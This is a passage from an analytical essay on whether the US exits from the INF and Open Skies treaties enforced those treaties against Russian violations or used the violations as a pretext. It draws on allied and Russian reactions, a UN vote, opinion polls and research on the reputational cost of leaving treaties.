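The best evidence that the United States wanted to enforce the treaty is that in December 2017 the State Department offered to stop the American missile research if Russia complied, as DW reported. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, told a Russian newspaper that the administration valued the treaty as "a pillar of international security and stability", according to the Congressional Research Service. If Russia had accepted, the United States would have had to keep observing the treaty, including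 in Asia. A government looking for an excuse to leave would have made the offer only if it was confident that Russia would refuse. After more than four years of Russian denials, the administration might well have been confident of that, so the offer is only modest evidence.

The offers that followed Trump's announcement count for less, because he had already said he was leaving. But SWP reports that in December 2017 the two sides arranged a meeting of technical experts, which had apparently not happened by the time Trump spoke. SWP thought the experts could have discussed exchanging flight data, watching test flights and inspecting sites in both countries. Russia might have used such talks to stall, as it had before, but a government trying to enforce the treaty would normally want to find out whether it would.

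The remedy for the Open Skies violations was much harder to identify, because American officials would not say what Russia had to do to keep the United States in the treaty. A government trying to enforce the treaty might reasonably have found Russia's concessions on Kaliningrad and military exercises too small, but it should have been able to say what would have been enough.

### What leaving cost the United States

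Stephen Sestanovich, a former American diplomat writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the INF Treaty favoured the United States. It did not limit the air- and sea-launched forces that the American defence of Europe mainly relied on, and it had required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. If Russia was getting the worse bargain, the United States gave up something valuable by leaving, which supports the enforcement reading.

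But the United States could hope to regain in Asia what it gave up in Europe, and Congress had already begun funding the weapons. In November 2017 lawmakers authorised $58 million for a road-mobile cruise missile and other responses to Russia. The missile would be conventional, with a range the treaty banned (Reif 2017, *Hill Wants Development of Banned Missile*). The research was legal, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russia Should Avoid Escalation* objected that it put the United States on a path to breaking the treaty.

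The United States tested such a missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. According to the Pentagon's account in *DOD Conducts Ground-launched Cruise Missile Test* (Howe, 2019), a conventional missile left a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and hit its target after more than 500 km. *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that it was a Tomahawk fired from an Mk 41, the type of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. The test made Russia's worry easier to understand, though it doesn't prove that the Romanian launchers could have done the same without extra equipment.

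The speed of the test is only weak evidence for the critics' view that Washington had wanted the missile all along. The Tomahawk and the Mk 41 were both decades old, and the United States had six months to combine them after suspending its obligations in February. More importantly, an enforcer would have hurried too, because in the treaty game leaving hurts a violator only if the leaver then arms. If an enforcer and an opportunist are about equally likely to run such a test, it does little to show which one the United States was.

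The cost test gives no clear answer for the INF Treaty, because officials focused mostly on Europe had something to lose by leaving, while those focused mostly on China had something to gain. For an observer thinking of Bolton, the first calculation, which gives 40%, is closer to correct than the second.

The United States lost much less by leaving Open Skies, because it kept its satellites and no longer had to replace its old observation aircraft. A government looking for an excuse to leave would therefore have had little reason to hesitate.

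### Would a smaller penalty have been enough?

Sestanovich accepted that any president would have felt obliged to respond to the 9M729, and thought the crucial question was how. The United States could have left the treaty but built only missiles the treaty had allowed. It could also have stayed in and suspended its obligations, an option Congress had pointed out. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's analysis of a defence bill, Congress considered Russia in material breach and the United States entitled to suspend the treaty for as long as the breach lasted. The House of Representatives had wanted to go further and declare the treaty no longer binding after a year unless the president certified that Russia was complying again, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped that provision.

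Still, the INF exit was not wildly disproportionate. Russia had already built missiles of a class the treaty banned, and leaving allowed the United States to do the same. A hidden violation also calls for a larger penalty than a visible one. The main objection is that the United States chose a penalty it could not easily reverse when a reversible one was available.

The Open Skies exit is harder to defend in this way, because the United States ended all its cooperation under the treaty over a few restricted flights a year. If a country trying to enforce a treaty would rarely choose such a blunt penalty, the choice is evidence that enforcement was not the goal, though impatience or carelessness could also explain it.

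### Agreements that the other side keeps

In May 2018, five months before he announced the INF exit, Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its terms. Suppose an enforcer, a state that leaves treaties because the other side broke them, would leave a deal the other side was keeping with a probability of 0.1, and any other kind of state would do so with a probability of 0.5. An observer who put the chance that the United States was an enforcer at 40% after the INF exit should then lower it to about 12%.

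Trump was not the first president to leave an agreement that the other side was keeping. In 2002 Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Ford defends both this exit and the INF exit in the National Institute for Public Policy symposium. He says the United States left the INF Treaty because Russia was cheating, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because North Korea and Iran were developing missiles. He thinks a state may properly leave a treaty even when its partner complies, if other facts have changed enough.

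Bolton and DeSutter made Ford's argument about the ABM Treaty against the INF Treaty in 2011, with China added to the list. This makes it harder to read the INF exit as pure enforcement. By the fifth test, a state that acts on this argument is not a dependable enforcer, even if it is honest about its reasons. But that honesty also helps the American case. Bush left the ABM Treaty without accusing anyone of cheating, which suggests that the United States does not need a violation as an excuse when it wants to leave a treaty.

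There is also some evidence that the violations were a real reason for leaving. The Trump administration stayed in New START, which Russia was then complying with, even though it wanted to renegotiate that treaty rather than extend it. Joe Biden extended it in 2021. A country deciding whether to sign an agreement with the United States has to consider several future presidents, and these cases suggest that it should not expect them all to behave alike.

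### Can a penalty with two motives be sincere?

In *The INF Treaty* (2019), the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka defends the exit but acknowledges that it was not only about Russia. He writes that the violation in some ways "gave the legal pretext" for competing harder with China. (The withdrawal clause did not require a violation, so the pretext was political rather than legal.) He sees nothing wrong with this, because arms control is a means to security and a government should drop it when it stops serving that end. If only one side complies, that side is merely restraining itself. He argues that leaving shows Russia that others will not keep to a treaty that it breaks. It also reassures the allies most worried about Russia, who might otherwise think that Washington would tolerate anything to save an agreement. The CSIS's *Leaving the INF Treaty Now Is the Right Call* adds that staying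 would have taught China and others the wrong lesson.

Lanoszka also expects benefits in Asia. The United States could build missiles to match China's. Russia, also free to build them, might aim some at China, and the two countries might come to trust each other less. This last benefit conflicts with the aim of enforcement, because it depends on Russia continuing to build the missiles that the penalty was supposed to stop. A government can prepare for Russia not complying without hoping for it, but it may not try very hard to make Russia comply if it expects to do well either way.

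Critics take the China motive as proof that Russia's violations were an excuse, but that motive alone doesn't prove it. The Nation's *Trump Is Launching a New, Terrifying Arms Race* calls coercing Russia the ostensible purpose and argues that Bolton and his colleagues had no interest in saving the treaty. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent may also want the flat for his daughter, but the eviction is still a penalty for not paying if he would have let a paying tenant stay. The Japan Times (2018) was surely right that "multiple considerations" drove the American decision, with Russian violations first among them. Most decisions to punish another state probably have more than one motive.

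To judge whether the violations were the reason for leaving, it helps to ask whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied. Obama would have stayed, and James Mattis gave every sign that he would have too. Judging by his article, Bolton would not have. Trump's remarks point both ways, and he had left the Iran deal without needing a violation.

The answer matters to a violator because a penalty deters only if compliance would have avoided it. In the treaty game, with a one-in-four chance of detection each year, a state complied if the weight *d* it put on the future was at least 0.8. Suppose that its partner may also leave for its own reasons, with a chance *f* each year, whether or not the state complies. The future benefits of complying are then less certain, and the condition becomes

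**d ≥ 0.8 / (1 − f)**.

If *f* is 5%, the required *d* rises to about 0.84. If *f* is 20%, the required *d* reaches 1, and no state that discounts the future at all will comply. A few officials who would leave anyway do limited damage as long as others usually overrule them. But once a partner expects those officials to win about one year in five, even a severe and well-deserved penalty no longer gives the partner a reason to comply.

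## How did Russia, China and American allies read the two exits?

Governments rarely say in public what they think of another country's motives, and after the two American exits most had reasons to keep quiet or distort their views. NATO members relied on American protection, Russia was answering an accusation, and China was building the kind of missile that the INF Treaty banned. Statements that went against a government's interests are therefore better evidence of its views than statements that served them, and its actions are usually better evidence than either.

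### How the allies came round on the INF Treaty

In July 2018 the leaders of all 29 NATO members declared that they wanted to preserve the INF Treaty. About three weeks before Trump announced the exit, James Mattis assured the allies that the United States would decide "in concert with our allies, as always." The announcement on 20 October therefore surprised them. Kubiak (2018), in *The INF Treaty: European Perspectives on the Impending U.S. Withdrawal*, describes reactions that depended largely on how each government wanted to deal with Russia. Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, called the decision a mistake and promised to try to save the treaty. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, telephoned Trump to stress how much it mattered to European security. But Gavin Williamson, the British defence secretary, said that Britain stood "absolutely resolute" with the United States, and Poland's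 foreign minister expressed understanding. The European Union asked Washington to consider what leaving would do to its own security and everyone else's, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trump right to call out Russia, but is quitting an arms control treaty the answer?*

Six weeks later, the allies all endorsed the American finding that Russia was in material breach. Shared intelligence had made the charge more credible, and a last-minute delay also made it easier for them to agree.

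Kubiak writes that Washington needed more than three years to persuade its allies, partly because some of them did not at first find the evidence compelling. *Russia, Germany, and the INF*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, attributes Germany's silence to domestic politics. It says that German, French, Dutch and other intelligence services had verified the charge, but the government in Berlin dreaded a new public argument about missiles and was then preoccupied with the refugee crisis and an election. SWP doubted that the allies had significant findings of their own. The two accounts could both be right if the European services mostly checked American material. Such checking is weaker evidence than independent discovery, but it still carries some weight because the services had little reason to confirm a charge that their governments did not want to hear.

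In November 2018 Andrea Thompson told reporters that the United States was sharing intelligence with NATO allies to help build support for its case, according to *European diplomats mount last-ditch effort to stop US scrapping INF treaty*, a news story reposted by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. On 20 November Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, said that "we know" Russia had not been complying for some time. On 30 November Coats publicly explained the two kinds of test.

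By then Washington was about to leave without any ultimatum. The Gazette (2018) reported that John Bolton had signed and circulated a memo conveying Trump's decision to pull out, and that American officials expected the withdrawal to begin on 4 December. Merkel met Trump at the G20 summit in Buenos Aires on 1 December and asked for more time to consult allies and press Russia again. Trump agreed to delay the formal notice by two months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short*.

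On 4 December Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. The same day, NATO's foreign ministers said they had concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty and that they "strongly support the finding of the United States" (UK government, *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*). The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* describes something like a trade, in which the allies asked for one last chance for diplomacy and "in turn" declared the breach. The delay let Merkel and others tell their voters that they had tried to save the treaty. It also meant that Russia would look responsible for the outcome if it did nothing for 60 days.

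The ultimatum is weaker evidence that the United States wanted Russia to comply, because Merkel proposed it over Bolton's resistance and Washington would otherwise have given notice without one. But Trump agreed to wait, which is some evidence that he was less determined than Bolton to leave at once.

Kubiak notes that the allies sided with Washington unconditionally and did not press it on Russia's complaints about the launchers in Romania. She thought NATO could have offered mutual inspections.

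When the United States suspended its obligations on 1 February 2019, NATO again emphasized Russia's conduct. Its *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recalled nearly six years of attempts to engage Moscow. On the day the treaty ended, Dominic Raab, the British foreign secretary, said that Russia had caused its collapse by "secretly developing and deploying" a missile that could reach European capitals. Poland's foreign ministry said that Russia bore sole responsibility and had left the United States no choice, as The Jerusalem Post (2019) reported.

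The allies were much less willing to help carry out the penalty. An American missile build-up in Europe would have needed bases there, and Kubiak found in December 2018 that no European government had offered to host the missiles. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary-general, had said that the alliance did not intend to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, though that statement did not rule out conventional ones. Maas ruled out rearmament in advance, and ECFR objected that Russia would not return to compliance if it expected no consequences. Some German politicians responded to the American announcement by calling for the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from Germany.

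So the allies' endorsement is good evidence that they believed Russia had cheated, but poor evidence that they thought leaving was the right answer, except perhaps in Britain and Poland, which had been sympathetic from the start.

### Why the same allies objected over Open Skies

In May 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave Open Skies, and eleven European members, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Czech Republic, responded with a joint statement of "regret". Their ministers accepted that Russia was breaking the rules but called the treaty "functioning and useful" (Masters, *Open Skies*). They also promised to keep implementing it. *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (Graef 2020) recounts that Germany, France, Poland and Ukraine had lobbied Washington to stay before the decision.

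Poland's support for keeping the Open Skies Treaty is especially informative because Poland strongly distrusted Russia and had suffered from the violation itself. It had backed the United States throughout the INF dispute, and Russia had imposed its limit on flights over Kaliningrad in response to a Polish flight.

The allies seem to have judged the Russian restrictions too minor to justify an exit. Graef writes that they wanted to settle the disputes in the treaty's commission, and he explains why that might have worked. Russia's 500 km limit on flights over Kaliningrad was only slightly too short for a crew to observe the whole region. On the Georgian border, an aircraft with a panoramic camera could photograph much of the closed 10 km strip from outside it, if it flew at the right altitude. Both problems might have had technical solutions, whereas Russia could hardly have compromised over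 the 9M729 without giving up the missile or cutting its range.

They also had more to lose, since most lacked the satellites to replace the flights. About a third of all Open Skies flights had been over Russia and Belarus. Members could also use a flight to send a political message. In December 2018, after a clash between Russia and Ukraine in the Kerch Strait, the United States and several European partners made a flight outside the usual quotas to show support for Ukraine. The INF Treaty had protected Europeans less tangibly. Kubiak calls it more a political symbol than a military restraint for them, because other Russian missiles could already reach them.

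Another explanation for the allies' reactions has little to do with the merits of either exit. No European NATO ally belonged to the INF Treaty, and once the United States left, there was nothing for them to preserve, so criticising Washington in 2019 would only have strained the alliance. Open Skies, however, could continue without the United States as long as Russia stayed, and most European and Canadian flights went over Russian territory. The May 2020 statement was probably meant partly to persuade Russia that the other members still wanted the treaty.

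The ministers still took a risk by publishing their objection, because Graef warns that visible opposition to the United States could damage NATO's standing. Their objection is therefore stronger evidence of their views than their earlier support. It suggests that close allies who believed the American account of the violations nevertheless thought the exit was a disproportionate response.

### Did Russia feel punished?

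Russian officials said they wanted to keep the INF Treaty. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov called it "not ideal in modern conditions" but still valuable, and said scrapping it would be "fundamentally counterproductive". Yet Russia suspended its obligations within a day of the American announcement. The Hill quotes Vladimir Putin as saying, "Our answer will be symmetrical", and promising that Russia would begin research and development because the Americans had said they would.

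Russia may have been glad to be free of the INF Treaty. *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* (Gray and Costlow, 2018), which favoured an American exit, traces Russian officials' open complaints about the treaty back to 2005. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American think tank that had a Moscow centre at the time, recorded a common Russian view that Mikhail Gorbachev had betrayed the country by signing the treaty. It also reported that some observers thought Moscow had outplayed Washington by getting the Americans to take the blame for ending an agreement Russia no longer wanted.

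Russia's protests may still have been sincere. Its best outcome was probably to keep both the treaty and the missile, so that only the United States observed the ban, and the exit ended that arrangement. But Russia would not destroy the missile to save the treaty, which suggests that it would rather have neither side bound than comply itself. By the end of 2018, compliance quite plausibly would not have changed Trump's mind, but that does not explain why Russia kept the missile during the years when Barack Obama's administration was plainly trying to stay in the treaty.

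Russia did not gain much vindication either, as NATO's statements did not blame Washington. In *Moscow and Washington Are Heading Down a Very Risky Path*, Pifer (2019) thought both countries were making a mistake but named the Russian missile as the primary cause of the treaty's end.

Russia responded differently to the Open Skies exit. In December 2019 Ryabkov said that Russia would not simply copy an American withdrawal, and in April 2020 Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, doubted that other members would follow the United States out. After the United States gave notice, Russian diplomats said that their country would continue with the treaty. But they called the American accusations groundless and would not return to full compliance in exchange for the United States reconsidering its exit.

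According to Graef, Moscow worried about losing its flights over the United States, but these had made up only 14% of its Open Skies flights, and it could move them to Europe and Canada. Russian officials also feared that NATO members would keep passing pictures of Russia to Washington, which would benefit from the treaty without admitting Russian aircraft. Graef suspected that this fear was more about Russia's status than about secrets, and suggested that the remaining members publicly promise not to share the pictures.

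Russia stayed in Open Skies for almost 13 months after the American exit and then left too. If it had felt released, it would have left at once, and if it had felt badly punished, it would have offered more to bring the United States back. The small share of flights it lost suggests a mild penalty, and staying also let Russia present itself as the more reliable member. Stephen Sestanovich thought that Russia's armed forces had wanted to escape limits of any kind for well over a decade. He told Masters that this gave them "a kind of alliance" with an American administration that also disliked arms control.

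### China's objection

China had little reason to see the American exit from the INF Treaty as a penalty for cheating. It was never a party to the treaty, yet American officials cited its missiles as a reason for leaving, and any missiles the United States built for Asia would probably threaten China first.

China's representative told the UN General Assembly in December 2018 that China opposed "any unilateral act of withdrawal" and hoped that the countries concerned would honour their commitments. He did not take sides on the 9M729. He also rejected a wider treaty, saying that bringing in more countries raised many legal issues, that many governments opposed it, and that China's own military build-up was reasonable and threatened no one.

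Chinese commentators were blunter. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Policy Alert #176* (2018), an American digest of foreign policy debates abroad, quotes the argument that missile deployments in Asia had "nothing to do with" the US-Russian treaty and that mixing the two would deepen mistrust. A cartoon in China Daily, a state newspaper, showed New START as the next treaty to go. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, thought Trump was trying to look tough on Russia before the November 2018 congressional elections.

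On these readings, the United States left opportunistically. But China would have had reason to object to any American exit, however sincere, because the INF Treaty had restrained two of its rivals without restraining China. China gave up nothing by supporting the treaty as long as nobody could make it join, so its statements are weak evidence of what its leaders privately concluded.

### The vote at the United Nations

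In October 2018, soon after Trump's announcement, Russia asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee to take up a resolution backing the treaty. It lost by 31 votes to 55, with 54 abstentions, according to the Inquirer's *Russia loses in vote to criticize US leaving missile treaty*. On 21 December it tried again in the full assembly with a draft that called on the parties to keep complying and to resume talks. The assembly rejected the draft by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution*.

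The assembly had agreed, at the United States' request, that the draft needed two-thirds of the members present and voting. Since abstentions do not count as votes under its rules, Russia needed 60 of the 89 votes cast, and it won fewer than half. The United States, the European Union's members, Japan, Turkey, Israel and Ukraine voted against, according to TASS. China, Iran, Syria, Russia's military allies and some Latin American countries voted in favour.

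The United States called it "disingenuous" for Russia to sponsor a resolution on a treaty it was violating, and several governments that valued the treaty agreed, so the vote should not be read as a vote on whether the United States should leave. New Zealand voted against the draft because it avoided the main issues, and wanted the two countries to settle compliance between themselves. Canada told Russia to save the treaty by dismantling its missiles. Poland's representative said that no treaty could last if only one side respected it, which comes close to describing exit as a form of enforcement.

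The abstainers were the largest group, and most of those who explained their votes declined to judge the dispute. Argentina and Peru said it was a matter for the parties. The Philippines broadly agreed with the draft but thought that distrust overshadowed it. Malaysia's representative, without saying how Malaysia had voted, said that it was in no position to decide whether Russia had violated the treaty. This was an honest answer for governments without intelligence services that could check the American evidence. It also shows a drawback of keeping the flight data secret, since most of the world did not see the intelligence that NATO members saw and did not endorse the finding.

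Iran came closest to calling the United States unreliable. Its representative linked the INF exit to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and spoke of a "destructive doctrine" of leaving agreements. Iran had kept that deal and lost the benefits anyway, which made it an interested party but also gave it direct experience of such a withdrawal.

The Russian Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the "connivance or thoughtless over-compromising" of the countries that rejected the draft resolution had enabled Washington to ruin the treaty, TASS reported. But the resolution could only have recommended compliance, and the United States would have been free to ignore it.

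### What the public and scholars thought

Pollsters asked Americans about the INF exit several times and asked Russians once about their own government's response. None of the polls below covered Open Skies.

| Who answered, and when | Number | For leaving | Against leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scholars of international relations, 23–27 October 2018 | 1,157 | about 10% | 83% |
| American adults, 28–30 October 2018 | 1,500 | 23% | 37% |
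| American registered voters, 7 January–1 February 2019 | 1,131 | 30% | 66% |
| American adults, 22–24 February 2019 | about 1,000 | 41% | 54% |
| Russian adults, on Russia's exit, 14–20 February 2019 | 1,613 | 44% | 40% |

Much of the apparent rise in support among ordinary Americans, from 23% to 41%, comes from how the pollsters asked. In the October poll of adults, by The Economist/YouGov (2018), 41% chose "neither" or "not sure". Only 18% had heard a lot about the exit, and 38% had heard nothing. Among people who took a side, support was 38% in October, 31% in January and 43% in February.

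The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Polls* (2019) reports the two February surveys, which the council ran with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. Levada's face-to-face survey had a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the 44 to 40 split is too close to tell which view was more common in Russia. In the two surveys, 87% of Americans and 74% of Russians wanted a new arms control agreement.

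Smeltz reports in *Scholars vs the Public* that 72% of Republicans supported leaving and 74% of Democrats opposed it. Since 90% of Republicans also wanted an agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons, she suggests that they were backing their president more than rejecting arms control. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can want a new agreement and still want to leave one that the other side is breaking.

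The January survey gives her suggestion some support. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had voters read a briefing and arguments for both sides, none of which mentioned Trump, before they chose. *Two-Thirds Oppose U.S. Withdrawal From Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), from the university's centre for security studies (CISSM), reports that 55% of Republicans and 51% of people who had voted for Trump then preferred to stay in the treaty.

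The wording may have favoured staying, however. According to the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2019), voters learned that each country accused the other of cheating and that both denied it. They could choose to start the six-month withdrawal process and leave if Russia did not change, or to stay and "redouble efforts" to address both sides' concerns, but not to stay and penalise Russia. About 65% found the argument for leaving convincing and 68% the argument against, which means many voters found both convincing. Some of those who chose to stay may have wanted a penalty milder than withdrawal, rather than more talks.

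The scholars were the most opposed. For its *2018 Snap Poll XI* (2018), the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary contacted 4,884 scholars across the United States, and about 24% replied. *There Really is an Expert Consensus* (Parajon, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) found that those who replied resembled the whole field in gender, rank and type of university. *Is Withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Really the End of the World?* (Dion, 2019) reports that about 20% of realists, who emphasise power and military strength, supported leaving, compared with under 5% of scholars in every other school of thought.

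TRIP also asked the opponents whether they would support or oppose leaving if they saw definitive evidence that Russia was violating the treaty. Smeltz gives figures of 61% for conservatives, 64% for moderates and 74% for liberals, but does not say whether these are the shares who would then support leaving or still oppose it. The first reading would mean that most of the opposition rested on doubt about the evidence, and the second that most of these scholars thought leaving was the wrong response even to proven cheating. The second reading fits better with liberals having been the most opposed initially, but the figures are too ambiguous to support either conclusion.

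None of these polls can show what governments concluded about American reliability. The American surveys mostly asked whether the United States should leave, and Levada asked Russians about Russia's own decision. Nobody in these samples had to decide whether to sign an agreement with Washington, and officials who do have to decide can use intelligence and private conversations that the public never sees. (Statistical studies of how governments treat states that leave treaties come closer to the question, and the next section turns to them.)

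A foreign negotiator would learn more from another question in the October 2018 poll, which covered international agreements in general. 43% of Americans said that presidents need to follow the agreements their predecessors signed, while 32% said that every president should be able to choose which to keep. About two-thirds of Republicans wanted presidents to be able to choose, according to YouGov's *Only 18% of people have heard a lot about withdrawal*. The question did not specify whether the other side had complied.

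## What does research say about the reputation of states that leave treaties?

If leaving a treaty gives a state a reputation for unreliability, other governments should make fewer agreements with it afterwards. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested this by comparing how governments treated states before and after they left treaties. The remaining members joined those states in fewer new treaties, while governments outside the treaty treated them as before. The data do not record why states left, so the study can't show whether the effect is the same when a state leaves because the other side cheated.

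### How governments treated 222 leavers

Schmidt used the United Nations' public treaty register, which covers 2,579 multilateral treaties for the years 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Many of the withdrawals were cooperative, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact ended it together in 1991. In 572 cases, one state left while others remained bound. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty this way, because one exit tends to prompt others, and members who expect more exits may change their behaviour in advance.

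He measured a state's cooperation with the leaver by counting, for each year, the treaties it ratified that the leaver had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States already belonged to, so its score towards the United States that year was four. He then matched each member of the abandoned treaty with up to five non-members that had been similar over the previous four years in how often they joined treaties with the leaver, how much they traded with it, and how powerful and democratic they were.

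He uses a method called difference-in-differences, which he illustrates with a small invented example. Two members of the abandoned treaty join the leaver in a total of three treaties before it leaves and one afterwards, so their average falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Four non-members join it in a total of four treaties before and two afterwards, so their average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The difference between the two drops, 0.5, is the estimated effect of belonging to the abandoned treaty.

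In the real data, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver over seven years than they would have if they had followed the non-members' trend. The drop was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four. The average treaty had about 25 members. Together they would have ratified about 368 treaties with the leaver over the seven years, but they ratified about 339. The leaver therefore lost roughly one ratification per member, which is a real loss but far from isolation.

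### Damaged relations or a lost reputation?

Withdrawals are public, so if governments took them as evidence that the leaver was unreliable, non-members should have reacted too. Schmidt found no significant change in their behaviour. He also considered whether states might leave simply because relations had already soured. In that case cooperation should have fallen before the exit, but when he moved the exit dates one to five years earlier, he found no consistent decline. He concludes that a state's reaction depends on whether the leaver had made its promise to that state. Members see the exit as a promise broken to them, may have to defend the treaty in public, and lose out if cooperation breaks down.

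The gap between members and non-members probably doesn't exist because non-members failed to notice the withdrawal. If it did, it should be widest for obscure treaties, and Schmidt found the opposite. The effect was larger for treaties with at least 20 members, for the charters of international organisations, and when the leaver was a major power. He found no significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members.

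His case study is France's exit in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pushed for harsher terms in their talks with France. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France, relative to other countries, for the next few years. The Soviet ambassador, meanwhile, said that his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. (This is weak evidence that Moscow still thought France reliable, since it had an obvious interest in splitting NATO.)

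NATO members' cooperation with France recovered by 1972, after the death of Charles de Gaulle, who had ordered the exit. France may be unusual, though. Across all the exits, the damage was about the same whether or not the country that left changed leaders in the following six years, so a government can't count on its next leader to repair it.

The evidence that exit damages relations is stronger than the evidence that it leaves a state's wider reputation intact. The 7.9% figure compares members with non-members, so it would miss any loss of trust that both groups shared. Schmidt checked the non-members separately, but he warns that this check has no comparison group. When a major power left, non-members seemed to join slightly fewer treaties with it afterwards, which matters for the United States. Joining a treaty with dozens of members also takes little trust in any one of them, so a government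 could decide that the United States was unreliable and still keep ratifying the same conventions.

Research does find wider effects for alliances, where reliability matters more. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites findings that other states seek out countries that have kept their alliance commitments, and give them better terms than they give countries that broke theirs.

### What the study can show about the American exits

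Neither American exit is in the data, which end in 2010. Schmidt also left out two-party treaties, because the register usually doesn't show which side ended one, and because either side could be responsible for a later drop in cooperation. That excludes treaties like the INF Treaty, which had two parties when Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones.

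The US exit from Open Skies looks like the most damaging kind of exit, since a major power left a large treaty that the other members publicly defended. The United States had commitments to its European allies under Open Skies but not under the INF Treaty, so Schmidt's theory implies that leaving Open Skies did more harm to relations with them, even though the missiles restricted by the INF Treaty were far more dangerous than the observation flights covered by Open Skies.

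The harm may also have spread to other subjects, since members cooperated less on human rights and the environment with a state that left an economic or security treaty. In a follow-up article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024), Schmidt argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but hinders negotiations elsewhere.

A bigger problem is that Schmidt's average combines exits made for different reasons. He expects the damage to depend on how legitimate an exit looks, and he contrasts leaving a defunct regional organisation with leaving an alliance during a war. Suppose that a tenth of the exits answered a violation and did no damage. The damage from the others would then need to average about 8.8% for the overall figure to be 7.9%. The average is therefore compatible with exits that answer a violation doing no damage, or doing as much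 as any other exit. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* separates two patterns of withdrawal to explain why states leave. Someone could apply a similar classification to Schmidt's data, though nine security exits would still be very few.

Counting ratifications also misses some of the ways states respond. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that violates security commitments may face rivals that arm, alliances that form against it, and partners that refuse informal cooperation. That argument is about violations, whereas the United States left both treaties under their withdrawal clauses. But a rival that expects new missiles may react to a lawful withdrawal in much the same way.

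### Excusable default

Lenders to governments have long had to judge broken promises by the reasons for them. In their 1988 paper *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck argue that governments that defaulted could often borrow again soon afterwards because lenders never expected full repayment in all circumstances. Both sides understand that the government will pay less after a shock such as a war or a collapse in export prices, and the lenders allow for this in the terms of the loan. A default for such a reason is "excusable", and the government keeps its reputation. If it defaults without an excuse, it has repudiated the debt and loses its access to loans. The government therefore pays when it can, as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it would save by repudiating.

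The political scientist Michael Tomz found a similar pattern in his history of government borrowing, *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). He argues that investors distinguish governments that pay in good times and bad, governments that pay only in good times, and governments that may default even when they could easily pay. A government's reputation changes when it acts differently from how investors expected it to act in the circumstances. A default during a depression therefore does little further harm to the reputation of a government that investors already expected to pay only in good times. A government that keeps paying through a depression, as Argentina did in the 1930s, can improve its reputation.

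Research on alliances has found something similar. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a broken alliance is informative only if a reliable state would have kept it. When many states are breaking their alliances at once, one more violation reveals little about the state responsible. They found that states were more likely to form new alliances with countries that had broken their word when many others were doing so than with countries that had done so when few others were. The paper's online appendix compares Malta and Mali, which each committed one violation, and predicts that Malta's reputation would suffer more.

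In a treaty, the unwritten understanding would be that each party complies as long as the other does. If so, a state that leaves because its partner cheated has kept its word, and others have no reason to trust it less. This is probably the best argument that enforcement need not damage a state's reputation, but it would not apply to the American exit from the Iran deal.

### Can other governments check the excuse?

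The theory works for debt partly because lenders can see a war or a fall in the price of copper. Some treaty violations are almost as visible. When Russia refused the flight near Orenburg, American and Canadian observers were there and had a signed flight plan. But the INF charge rested on secret data about missile flights that most governments could not check.

Suppose a state that leaves a treaty without an excuse loses 8% of its new agreements, a state with a good excuse loses none, and other governments reduce the penalty in proportion to their confidence in the excuse. If they can check the excuse, an honest state loses nothing and a dishonest one loses the full 8%. If they can't, and think the accusation is as likely to be true as false, both lose 4%, so secrecy hurts the honest state and helps the dishonest one.

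A state that leaves a treaty over a violation also faces a rebuttal from the government it accuses, whereas a borrower that blames a bad harvest does not. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, describe how accused governments defend their reputations. Observers judge first whether the accused state was responsible and then whether it is likely to repeat the violation, and the state tries to influence both judgements. It may deny the charge, call the monitor biased or say that the violation was an accident. If that fails, it may play the violation down or promise to do better.

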